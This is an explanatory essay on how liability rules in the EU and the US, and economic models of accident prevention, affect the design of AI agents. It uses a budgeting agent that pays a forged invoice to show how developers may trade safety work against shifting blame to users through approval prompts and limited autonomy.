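# How liability rules shape the design of AI products

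## Who can be made to pay when an AI product causes harm

Liability law determines who bears the cost when a product injures people or loses them money. Whoever suffers the loss bears it unless the law shifts it to someone else. With an AI product, the cost can usually fall on up to four parties. The developer builds the AI model or system. The deployer is a different business that offers or runs the system in its own service. The user instructs the system or relies on its output. A third party is anyone harmed who did not make, run or use the system.

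Liability rules also influence companies before any harm occurs. A developer that expects to pay for harm can spend money to make it rarer, or it can design the product so that somebody else is held responsible. For example, adding a confirmation button makes a wrong payment look more like the mistake of the person who pressed it. Both approaches reduce the developer's exposure, meaning the damages it can expect to pay, but only the first reduces the number of people harmed. Which approach is cheaper depends on what a court will ask after harm occurs, so the law needs to be explained first.

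### One payment, several possible payers

Suppose a woman uses a household-budget app that includes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The app company, called the deployer, buys the agent from a developer. She connects her email and a bank account she shares with her brother, and tells the agent to pay the month's bills. One email is a forged invoice for $2,000 from somebody posing as their plumber. The agent pays it, half with her money and half with her brother's. Her brother has never opened the app. By the time either of them notices, the fraudster has vanished.

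The story is invented, but banks have found personal AI agents at work inside customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026). In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, 2026). On 13 October, the bank also warned that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the losses themselves (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). By late November, major US banks generally were giving the same warning, according to Michelle's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

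The fraudster owes the $2,000, but nobody will collect it from him. That leaves the developer, the app company, the bank, the woman and, by default, her brother to bear the loss. *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce*, an American Banker interview about JPMorgan's payments business, raises the same question of who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. The consumer or the merchant could pay, or the bank could simply refund the money. The interviewee points out that when a purchase goes wrong, the customer calls the bank first.

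US rules on electronic payments cap what a customer loses to an unauthorised transfer, but they generally do not count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer handed over the means of access herself and has not told the bank to stop honouring it. That is roughly the woman's position, although the rules were written when customers gave that access to people, not software. The bank may also have a claim of its own. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* require anyone who uses the bank's systems to reach accounts they do not own to cover the bank's losses. The bank would have to convince a court that this binds the company behind an agent.

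### What a claimant has to show

Most claims against the developer or the app company would rest on negligence, which makes a defendant pay only if it took less care than the law requires. Care means any money or effort a party puts into making harm less likely or less severe. The brother would have to point to a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken, such as holding the first payment to any new payee for a day. *AB 316* (California Legislature, 2025), a legislative analysis, sets out California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the victim's own carelessness caused the injury.

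Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm caused, however careful the payer was. Under a pure version, the brother would only need to show that the agent's payment caused his loss. Product liability is often called strict liability, but a claimant must normally also prove a defect. US law recognises three kinds of defect, and Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces how courts came to treat them differently.

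- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own blueprint. The textbook case is a bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. In the running case it would be a faulty release that left out a payee check which the specification called for.
- A design defect lies in the blueprint itself. The agent worked exactly as planned, and the plan let it pay strangers on the strength of an email.
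- A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a risk that is not obvious, for instance that the agent cannot reliably spot a forged invoice.

Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design. For design defects, as Sharkey explains, most American courts weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, and for warnings they ask what was reasonable. Software rarely has manufacturing defects because every copy is the same. A lawsuit over an AI agent will therefore mostly concern design or warnings, where supposedly strict liability is closer to negligence. This gives developers good reason to care whether a court will find their design reasonable.

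When several parties share the blame, two more rules determine how much a victim can collect and from whom. Suppose a court assigns 50 percent of the fault to the developer, 20 percent to the app company and 30 percent to the woman, who gave a program unrestricted access to a shared account. Comparative fault reduces a victim's damages by the victim's own share, so her claim for $1,000 falls to $700. Her brother did nothing wrong and can claim the full $1,000. Under joint and several liability, he can collect all of it from any one of the three, and that party can then seek repayment from the others. If each party owes only its own share, he must collect $500 from the developer, $200 from the app company and $300 from his sister, and if the app company has gone out of business, he is $200 short. Some US states also let a court assign a share to the absent fraudster. This reduces every other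 share, and where liability is not joint, the brother does not recover the difference.

### The European Union

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers liable without fault for damage that defective products cause to natural persons. The original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives that date. A later correction changed it to "after December 8", according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so the new law covers an AI agent released on 9 December 2026. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* also gives the corrected date.

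Earlier products stay under the old rules, though software may not stay there for long. Under the directive, a substantially modified product counts as newly supplied from the time it is modified, even if the change comes through an update or the system's continued learning. Unless product-safety law sets another threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also adds or changes a hazard. Giving a budgeting assistant the ability to send money could well qualify.

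The law now expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud by subscription. The developer of an AI system is a manufacturer, and so is a business that puts its own name on a product someone else made. The app company in the running case would therefore be a manufacturer if it sold the agent under its own brand. When both are liable for the same damage, they are liable jointly and severally. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The law does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

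The directive has a single test of defect, whereas American law has three categories. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person may rightly expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, the effect of other products connected to it, and the needs of its intended users. The recitals, which guide interpretation, count misuse as foreseeable use if it is not unreasonable, such as operating a machine without concentrating. A woman who taps "approve" on her phone without reading is much the same kind of user. The recitals also state that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer can escape liability if the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have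 revealed the defect, unless a member state removes that defence, as Finland does. The defence would not help here, because invoice forgery has been known for too long.

The other important test is control. Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the product left its hands. The directive keeps that defence, except where the defect results from software, updates, missing safety updates or substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it supplies a component or authorises someone else to supply it, makes or consents to a modification, or can still send updates. A developer that hosts its agent on its own servers hardly ever loses control in this sense. Its control over add-ons is less certain. It controls another company's payment tool if it presents the tool as part of the agent, but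 not if it merely makes connecting the tool technically possible. Two developers can therefore have different liabilities even if their products behave identically on the woman's phone.

An outsider's act, such as the fraudster's, does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, but a victim's own fault can. The woman's carelessness could therefore reduce her claim, but it would not normally reduce her brother's, since he is not responsible for her. An approval button that shifts blame to the user gives the manufacturer little protection against claims from other people who are harmed. The directive also bars contract terms that limit what a manufacturer owes the victim, and it eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases.

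These rules help the siblings less than they seem to, because their loss is financial. The directive compensates death, personal injury including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. It does not cover "pure economic loss", a financial loss that does not result from one of those harms. If the agent had also deleted the brother's family photographs, he could claim the cost of restoring them, unless he had a free backup. To recover his $1,000, he needs some other law. ActuIA draws the same contrast between the new liability of agent sellers and JPMorgan's warning: sellers are liable for injuries and lost files, while customers bear the financial loss.

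National rules on fault or contract may still help, but they vary. French law compensates financial loss caused by negligence fairly readily, while German law mostly does not unless there is a contract. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove where an AI system was involved, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about what the withdrawal left unresolved in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Stanciuc (2026) found lawmakers split over bringing such rules back in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

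The new directive is also not yet law in every member state. All 27 must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage, including France, and five with no known progress, including Spain. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt it in the autumn. If a state misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot sue a private company on the directive alone. National judges must interpret existing law consistently with the directive as far as that law allows, but this is a weaker basis for a claim.

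### The United States

American liability law is mostly state law made by judges, and little of it addresses AI agents. Eastland (2026) reported in October, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, that the Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to new safety rules, but that few precedents establish who pays for the harm a rogue agent causes or how careful its developer must be. Bills pending in Congress could change that.

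It has long been unclear whether software counts as a product. Courts have traditionally excluded services from strict product liability, and many have asked whether the thing sold was tangible. Sharkey argues that both tests work poorly for AI and that the scale of harm it can cause justifies treating it as a product.

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of her claims. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its conversations. She also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. This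 was an early ruling by a trial judge and doesn't bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before a jury heard the case. Lawyers can still argue from Conway's distinction. In the running case, the siblings would do better to base their claim on the missing payee check than on anything the agent told the woman.

They would also have trouble recovering purely financial losses under American law. Product liability typically concerns physical injury or property damage, as Sharkey notes, and courts in most states are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence claims between strangers. The woman has a contract with the app company, though its terms may not help her. Her brother has no contract with either company, so his claim is the weakest even though he is the least to blame.

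In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The state legislature made this rule through a bill known as AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code and has applied since 1 January 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. The bill's sponsor presented it as a guardrail that would keep someone accountable (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

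The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 316* reproduces, still lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of anyone else. The developer in the running case cannot defend itself in a California court by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that the woman approved the payment or that the app company switched off the payee check. Foreseeability may give defendants the most room. Learning systems can behave in ways their makers do not foresee, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) gives this as a reason why courts may struggle to apply ordinary liability rules to them. Judges will have to decide how far the argument that nobody could have predicted the harm differs from the defence that the statute forbids.

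Colorado has gone further by dividing fault between developers and deployers in a statute, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Its fault rules apply only to discrimination claims over "consequential decisions", meaning decisions about people's access to things like jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026 (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

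Within that field, courts must divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. The act creates no new joint and several liability. It also voids contract terms that require one company to indemnify the other for the other's own discriminatory acts. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for", and only if the system materially influenced the decision. The act does not cover a chatbot that gives people information or answers their questions if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids using it for them.

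The Colorado act's test is more favorable to developers than the EU directive's because it depends largely on the uses the developer agreed to, rather than the uses a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. A company can quickly narrow its documented uses without changing the code or how people use the product.

### Facts a designer can change

Much of this law turns on a handful of facts, and a product's designers settle many of them before any harm occurs.

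| Fact | Why it matters | What a designer could change in the bill-paying case |
|---|---|---|
| Who had control | In the EU, a manufacturer that can still send updates answers for software defects that arise later | Whether the developer hosts and updates the agent or hands over a copy for the app company to run alone |
| Who received a warning | A missing warning can be a defect; a clear one can make the user look careless | Whether the app mentions forged invoices at sign-up, before each payment or nowhere |
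| Who gave approval | Approval is evidence of the user's comparative fault | Whether the woman confirms every payment, only those to new payees, or none |
| Who modified the product | In the EU, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer | Which safety settings the app company can switch off |
| What the records show | Each side needs proof of the four facts above | What the agent logs, for how long, and who can read it |

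## The economics of choosing between less harm and less exposure

Economists have had a standard model of accident prevention since the 1970s, developed largely with cars and pedestrians in mind. It predicts how much a company will spend to make accidents rarer. Economists need one more variable to predict when a developer will shift liability instead of preventing accidents.

Some legal scholars doubt that older models of liability fit AI, because nobody can fully predict what a learning system will do. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) concludes from an economic analysis that AI agents mostly raise the same problems as ordinary products. He makes exceptions for very complex systems and for those whose benefits go largely to people who don't pay for them.

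### The Hand formula

A judge contributed the best-known piece of the model. In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier with five others, shortly after two men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and it sank. The bargee, who was employed to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak, and two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat.

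Did his absence count against the barge's owner? In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depends on three quantities: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the loss L if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L.

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and it made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The careless owner was also a victim, so the formula applies as readily to a user who approves a payment without checking it as to the developer that built the agent.

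Suppose that an AI agent causes expected harm of $100 per 1,000 tasks, and that better error checking would cut this to $60 but cost the developer $30. The relevant P × L is the $40 of harm that the checking would prevent. The checking costs less than that, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent.

### Care and activity

Shavell (2005) states the same idea in general form in *Liability for Accidents*. Let x be what an injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm. The cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care, x\*, minimizes this sum.

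Under strict liability, the injurer pays for its care and for all the harm, so its cost is x + p(x)h and it chooses x\*. Under negligence, with the legal standard set at x\*, an injurer that meets the standard pays only x\*. If it fell short, it would pay for both its care and the harm, which comes to more, so it again chooses x\*. The developer in the example therefore installs the error checking under either rule. This reduces its cost from $100 to $90 under strict liability ($30 of care and $60 of remaining harm) and to $30 under negligence.

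The two rules differ over who bears the remaining $60 of harm. Under negligence the victims do, so the product's price leaves it out. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that this makes the activity level too high, meaning how much people use or sell a product as distinct from how carefully they do it. In his example, a taxi firm's drivers all take due care but still occasionally hit a pedestrian. The firm doesn't pay for that harm, so fares are too low and people take too many rides.

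Suppose 1,000 agent tasks are worth $70 to users, and ignore every cost except care and harm. In a competitive market, the price under negligence is $30, so users buy the tasks even though they cost society $90. Under strict liability the price is $90, so users don't buy them. In symbols, if b(z) is the benefit from z units of activity, the socially optimal level of activity is where the benefit of one more unit, b′(z), has fallen to x\* + p(x\*)h, the cost of care plus expected harm. A careful injurer under negligence keeps increasing activity until b′(z) has fallen to x\*, the cost of care alone.

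Courts could in principle rule on activity as well as care, but they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how many payments an agent ought to make. Strict liability makes those decisions unnecessary, but it can lead a developer to supply too little where Herbosch's second exception applies, because the developer pays for all the harm but can't charge for all the benefit.

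### Precautions a court cannot see

Shavell pointed out in 1980 that under negligence, an injurer has little reason to get right anything the legal standard leaves out. The level of activity is one example, and he gave a firm's research into safety technology as another. His 2005 survey adds how often a driver glances at the mirror. Nobody can prove afterwards how often the driver looked, so the fear of being found negligent does little to encourage looking.

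Much of the care that goes into an AI system is hard for a court to assess. A court can easily see whether an agent has a spending cap, a warning screen or an "approve" button, but it is harder to judge how thoroughly testers looked for rare failures, or whether another month of testing before release would have been worth it. Internal documents disclosed in a lawsuit make this easier, but a judge still has to decide how much testing was enough.

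Suppose $30 of error checking would prevent $40 of harm, but no court could assess the checking, and the developer has already met every standard that courts do apply. Under negligence, the developer skips the checking because it wouldn't reduce its liability, and society loses $40. Under strict liability, the checking saves the developer $40 in damages, so it goes ahead. Strict liability rewards every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even if nobody outside the company knows about it, because the court only has to measure the harm.

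American design-defect claims share this weakness because they work much like negligence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that the claimant has to show a reasonable alternative design. A claimant will naturally pick one that a jury can picture, such as a confirmation screen. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer visible features over invisible ones, even apart from any wish to shift blame.

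### When the user can take care too

The woman whose agent paid a forged invoice could have checked the invoice herself. If y is the victim's spending on care, the aim is now to minimise x + y + p(x, y)h. Under pure strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have no financial reason to take care. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. With that defence, or under any common version of negligence, each side does best by taking proper care if it expects the other to do the same.

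That result covers care only. Shavell proved in 1980 that no liability rule based on the harm and on how careful each side was can also get both sides' activity levels right. Each side would have to bear the whole loss, and damages that one receives are damages that the other pays. (Making the injurer pay the state, while victims bear their own losses, would work, but then nobody compensates the victims.)

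Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic study of accidents, proposed a simpler approach. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted to replace inquiries into fault with strict liability for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. His goal was to minimise the combined cost of accidents, prevention, spreading risk and running the legal system. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Hirschoff argued that a test of this kind was better than Hand's because a court would only have to decide which party had been better placed to weigh burden against risk and act on the result, rather than weigh them itself.

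An expert group advising the European Commission recommended in 2019 that losses from new digital technologies should fall on the cheapest cost avoiders or the cheapest takers of insurance, according to *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022). Shavell cautions in his survey that the idea of a cheapest cost avoider assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, by a single step. With AI agents, the developer and the user can usually each prevent some of the harm, and the best outcome may require both to act.

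Even so, asking who can prevent harm cheaply is a useful check on where liability falls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that current law fits layered systems poorly. The person who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, but whoever designed the faulty memory or retrieval layer that caused the error is not.

### Adding a way to move liability

In the standard model the law fixes each party's share of liability. An AI developer can influence its own share through design. Write the developer's cost as

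c + sH,

where c is what it spends on a feature, H the expected harm, and s the share of that harm it has to pay for. Care lowers H, and blame relocation lowers s.

Suppose the same developer is initially liable for all the harm and has two options. Option A is the error checking from before. Option B is an approval prompt, which makes the agent ask the user to confirm each action. The prompt costs the developer $5 and takes up $20 worth of users' attention. It reduces harm only from $100 to $95, because most people approve nearly everything. But suppose courts then put 70% of the liability on users because they approved the actions.

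| Per 1,000 tasks | No change | A: error checking | B: approval prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's spending | $0 | $30 | $5 |
| Users' attention | $0 | $0 | $20 |
| Expected harm | $100 | $60 | $95 |
| Cost to society | $100 | $90 | $120 |
| Cost to developer if liability cannot move | $100 | $90 | $100 |
| Cost to developer if B moves 70% of liability | $100 | $90 | $33.50 |

If the developer cannot shift liability to users, it picks A, which is also best for society. If it can, it picks B, because it then pays $5 for the prompt and 30% of $95 in damages, or $33.50 in total. B is no better for society than leaving the product alone, because the prompt costs $5 to build and reduces harm by $5. The developer saves $66.50 compared with leaving the product alone, and users take on the same amount in liability.

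Approval prompts can still be worthwhile if they prevent enough harm. A prompt that prevents a fraction r of the harm costs society $25 + $100(1 − r), so it is better than doing nothing if it prevents more than 25% of the harm, and better than A if it prevents more than 35%. A prompt that appears only before payments to strangers might well prevent that much.

The developer has little reason to find out whether the prompt prevents harm. With 70% of the liability gone, B costs the developer $35 even if the prompt prevents none, compared with $90 for A. The developer would still prefer B if the prompt made users so complacent that harm rose to $280. Shifting about 11% of the liability is enough to make B the cheaper choice for the developer.

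Relocation also weakens the developer's incentive to do real safety work afterwards. Suppose the developer has the prompt in place and then considers adding the error checking. The checking would cost $30 and remove two-fifths of the remaining $95 of harm, or $38, so society would benefit from it. But the developer would save only its 30% share, $11.40, so it leaves the checking out.

Developers have the strongest incentive to shift liability when they would otherwise owe the most. Under strict liability, a developer owes for all the harm that remains, however careful it has been. Under negligence, a developer sure of having met the standard of care owes nothing, so it has no liability to shift. But few AI developers can be sure, because so little case law defines the standard, and a prompt is cheap protection in case a court finds their error checking inadequate.

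### Why the price might undo the gain

Many economists would raise a serious objection, which is that the developer can't gain by shifting costs onto users who know about them, because those users will pay less for the product. Option B costs users $86.50, made up of $20 of attention and $66.50 of expected liability. If they know that, they will pay $86.50 less. Adding this lost revenue to the developer's own $33.50 brings its total to $120, the full cost to society. Option A still costs the developer $90, so it chooses A.

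Shavell's 1980 article describes how much this depends on what customers know. He considered cases where the victims are customers, and asked whether sellers would take the right amount of care and customers would buy the right amount of the product. The results below are for harm that only the seller can prevent.

| What customers know | Strict liability | Negligence | No liability |
|---|---|---|---|
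| Each seller's risk | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |
| Only the average risk | Efficient | Efficient | Inefficient |
| Not even the average risk | Efficient | Inefficient | Inefficient |

The "no liability" column shows what a developer would achieve by moving all its liability to users. This shift does no damage if customers know each seller's risk, because they compare what Shavell calls the "full" price, the sticker price plus the losses they expect to bear. In his food poisoning example, if diners know which restaurants are dirty, the owners clean up without being held liable. If diners know only the average risk, a clean restaurant can't charge more for its meals, and care declines everywhere. Strict liability works even when customers don't know the risk, because the price already includes it, but only for losses that money can compensate.

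Some evidence suggests that users' liability influences the companies that design their tools. In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo (2019) describe their earlier study of American medical devices between 1985 and 2005. After a state limited what doctors could owe in malpractice cases, device patents fell by about 15% on average, and they fell most in the fields where doctors faced the most claims. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits apparently wanted fewer devices that would help them avoid errors. However, patents are an imperfect measure of safety, and the most influential patents did not decline. Doctors are also unusually likely to consider liability when they choose tools, because they know the risks of their own procedures and are used to malpractice claims. A household buying a budgeting app usually lacks that knowledge and experience.

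The price argument has also led some economists to doubt whether product liability is worth having. *The Law and Economics of Products Liability* (Hylton, 2013) reports Polinsky and Shavell's conclusion that the case for it is weak for many products. Estimates in Shavell's survey suggest that the system costs a dollar or more to administer for every dollar that reaches a victim. If prices already give sellers a reason to make products safer, that expense buys little extra safety.

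Li and colleagues note that bargaining can replace liability rules only if the parties can deal with each other easily and know what affects the risk. Both conditions are doubtful for AI, because companies along the supply chain know very different amounts about the system and some victims have no dealings with any of them.

The other reason applies even between well-informed companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider invests in safety, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then decide what safety work to add before competing for customers. Because the firms bear the cost of accidents, the provider can charge them more for a safer model. But it has already invested by the time they bargain, and it receives only part of the gain. If error checking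 cost the provider $30 and saved its customers $40, a provider that received half the savings would get back only $20.

Making the provider itself liable leads to similar results in Tsoy's model. The paper covers routine errors that more training data can reduce, but not catastrophes. Its main measure of welfare also omits harm to consumers from accidents, so the paper is better evidence about what companies will do than about what would be best for the public.

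### When users answer for harm to others

The price argument looks weakest for third parties. The brother in the bill-paying case bought nothing, so he can't demand a lower price. But if his sister has to compensate him, she has a reason to consider his loss when she chooses an agent. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, worked out when that reason is enough for the price argument to hold.

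In one economic model, makers in a competitive market choose how much to spend on safety. The consumer sees how safe the product is, buys it, and then decides how carefully to use it. Safer design and more careful use both make an injury to an outsider less likely. If the consumer can pay in full for any injury, holding only the consumer liable is efficient. The consumer then uses the product carefully and pays extra for a safe design, and the right number of products is sold because the price plus the expected liability equals the true cost.

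The result changes if consumers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages. Because they bear only part of the harm, they take too little care, buy too much, and won't pay for safety that mostly protects other people. Manufacturers design products to suit them. Hay and Spier show that the best strict liability rule in this case is "residual-manufacturer liability", under which consumers pay as much of the damages as they can and the manufacturer pays the rest. Consumers are still not careful enough, but the manufacturer now has the right incentive to make the product safe, and the price reflects the harm.

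They also found that this rule can backfire when customers differ. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and none of its users could pay damages. Of every 100 users, 99 are harmless and value it at $12.99, while one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. If the manufacturer has to cover the harm, the average cost rises to $13. The harmless users stop buying, and the price rises to $310 for the dangerous user, who still buys. Society would be better off if the manufacturer were not liable.

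A related problem arises when the seller can't tell which customers are able to pay damages. The solvent ones then choose products that are safer than necessary, to avoid paying for other people's accidents through the price. Residual liability is still better overall if enough customers are insolvent.

These objections depend on manufacturers being unable to tell their customers apart, so they apply less to some AI developers. A gun maker knows almost nothing about what happens after the sale, but a developer that hosts an agent on its own servers can see much of how people use it. Galasso and Luo expect that monitoring for hazardous behaviour may become cheap enough for producers to redesign the product in response. A developer that can see how its product is used could also charge reckless users more or restrict what they can do, which strengthens the case for making it pay the damages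 that users cannot.

### When relocation pays

The price argument and Hay and Spier's results together give three conditions under which a developer gains by moving liability to users.

Users may misjudge the risk. Few people who install a budgeting app could say how often it accepts a forged invoice, let alone what share of the loss a court would assign to them. If users notice the $20 of attention that the prompt takes but count only a fraction f of the $66.50 of liability, option B costs the developer $53.50 + $66.50f, including lost revenue, and beats A whenever f is below about 55%. If users think the agent goes wrong half as often as it does, f is 50%, B costs the developer $86.75, and users bear $33.25 of liability per 1,000 tasks that they did not expect.

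Users may also be unable to pay. A user who could pay only half of a court's award would likewise count only half of it, and the developer would again choose B. If each party owes only its own share, the victims then bear the missing $33.25. Under joint and several liability, they could collect it from the developer, provided the developer was liable at all, and B would again cost the developer $120. This result is close to that of Hay and Spier's residual rule. The same reasoning applies to users who can pay but are unlikely to be held responsible, perhaps because nobody can trace the harm to them.

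The remaining condition is that users cannot observe the developer's safety effort, even if they have a fair idea of the average risk. Suppose every agent on the market has an approval prompt and users carry 70% of the liability. One developer considers adding the $30 of error checking behind its prompt, which would save it $11.40 in damages and save its users $26.60. If users could see the improvement, they would pay up to $26.60 more, and the developer would come out as much as $8 ahead. If they can't see it, the developer would lose $18.60, so it leaves the error checking out.

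Hidden effort is probably the easiest of these problems for a market to solve. Shavell noted that customers who realise they can't judge a risk may insist on a guarantee, which makes the seller liable again and restores its reason to be careful. A large company buying an agent for its finance department can ask the developer to promise to cover losses, and can buy elsewhere if the developer refuses. The woman with the budgeting app lacks that bargaining power, may well underestimate the risk, and could struggle to repay her brother if the agent emptied their account. The model therefore predicts more blame relocation in products for consumers and small firms than in those for large corporate customers, even if the underlying system is the same.

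## How liability changes the autonomy developers build

An AI system's autonomy is the range of situations it handles without a human decision, and its developer chooses that range. A wider range costs more money because the system has to work in more situations. A narrower range leaves more decisions to the user. If something then goes wrong, the user's decision came between the system and the harm, so the developer may be able to shift liability to the user.

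Economists have found that developers who fear lawsuits design products that hand control back to the human too often under some conditions, and build too much autonomy under others. A lot depends on whether the developer pays for accidents the machine causes or for those that happen after it hands control back.

### Users who stop paying attention

In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) work through a case in which the developer builds too little autonomy. The developer decides how autonomous to make an AI system, such as a self-driving car, and what to charge for it. When the system can't handle a situation, the user has to intervene, which takes 40 units of effort. Without the system, she does everything herself. She has to intervene in 60% of situations with a low-autonomy system and 20% with a high-autonomy one.

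A driver who seldom has to intervene stops paying attention and then intervenes badly. In the example, an intervention causes expected harm of 10 with no AI, 20 with the low-autonomy system and 30 with the high-autonomy one. The cost to society is the development cost plus the probability of an intervention times the sum of its effort and harm. For the low-autonomy system, this is 5 + 0.6 × (40 + 20) = 41.

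A quarter of the users are "naive". They don't realise their attention slips, and they expect their interventions to do no harm. They will pay only for the effort the system saves them, which is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 for low autonomy and 0.8 × 40 = 32 for high. The other users are "sophisticated" and foresee the harm. The table assumes that the manufacturer charges the price naive users will pay and that everyone buys.

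| | No AI | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the user must intervene | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Expected harm per intervention | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Development cost | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Cost to society | 50 | 41 | 39 |
| Price | – | 16 | 32 |
| Manufacturer's profit if users are liable | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| Manufacturer's profit under strict liability | 0 | −1 | 1 |

High autonomy is best for society, even though each intervention does three times as much harm as an unassisted user would. It costs 20 more to develop than low autonomy but saves 16 in effort and 6 in harm. If users are liable, the manufacturer can charge for the saved effort but not for the reduced harm, because naive buyers don't know about the harm. The extra 16 in revenue doesn't cover the extra 20 in development costs, so the manufacturer earns more from low autonomy and builds that instead.

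Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for the harm, which is an expected 12 with low autonomy and 6 with high autonomy, so it builds the high-autonomy product. This rule is broader than actual product liability because the manufacturer pays even when the product has no defect and the user's own poor decision caused the accident.

The manufacturer could earn more than 1, though, by raising the price. With the manufacturer liable, a sophisticated user would pay 42 for high autonomy, because it saves her 32 of effort and spares her the 10 of harm she would be liable for without it. Selling only to these users earns 0.75 × (42 − 6) − 25 = 2. The naive users, who make up the other quarter, then go without high autonomy, and the cost to society rises to 48, compared with 41 when users were liable.

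Obidzinski and Oytana's example applies the higher price only to the high-autonomy system. The same arithmetic for low autonomy gives a price of 26 and a profit of 0.75 × (26 − 12) − 5 = 5.5. A manufacturer free to choose both price and design would therefore return to low autonomy even under strict liability, and sell it only to sophisticated users, at a cost to society of 44.5. So strict liability produces the better product in this example only if something keeps the price down. The example's profit of 11 under user liability is also slightly too high. Sophisticated users who are liable would pay only 14 for low autonomy, because it raises their expected harm from 10 to 12. Selling to everyone at 14 still earns 9, so the manufacturer's choice under user liability doesn't change.

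The general model makes the same point with a continuous choice. Let π be the share of situations the system handles alone and H the expected harm per intervention, so that total expected harm is (1 − π)H. More autonomy makes interventions rarer but also worse. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that total harm still falls, and accept that it may not where decisions are complex. If users carry a share α of the liability, a manufacturer selling to everyone keeps adding autonomy until

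marginal development cost = effort saved + (1 − α) × harm avoided.

From society's standpoint, all of the harm avoided should count, but the manufacturer counts only its share, 1 − α. Any α above zero therefore leads to too little autonomy. The manufacturer's share plays the same role as s in the earlier model of blame relocation.

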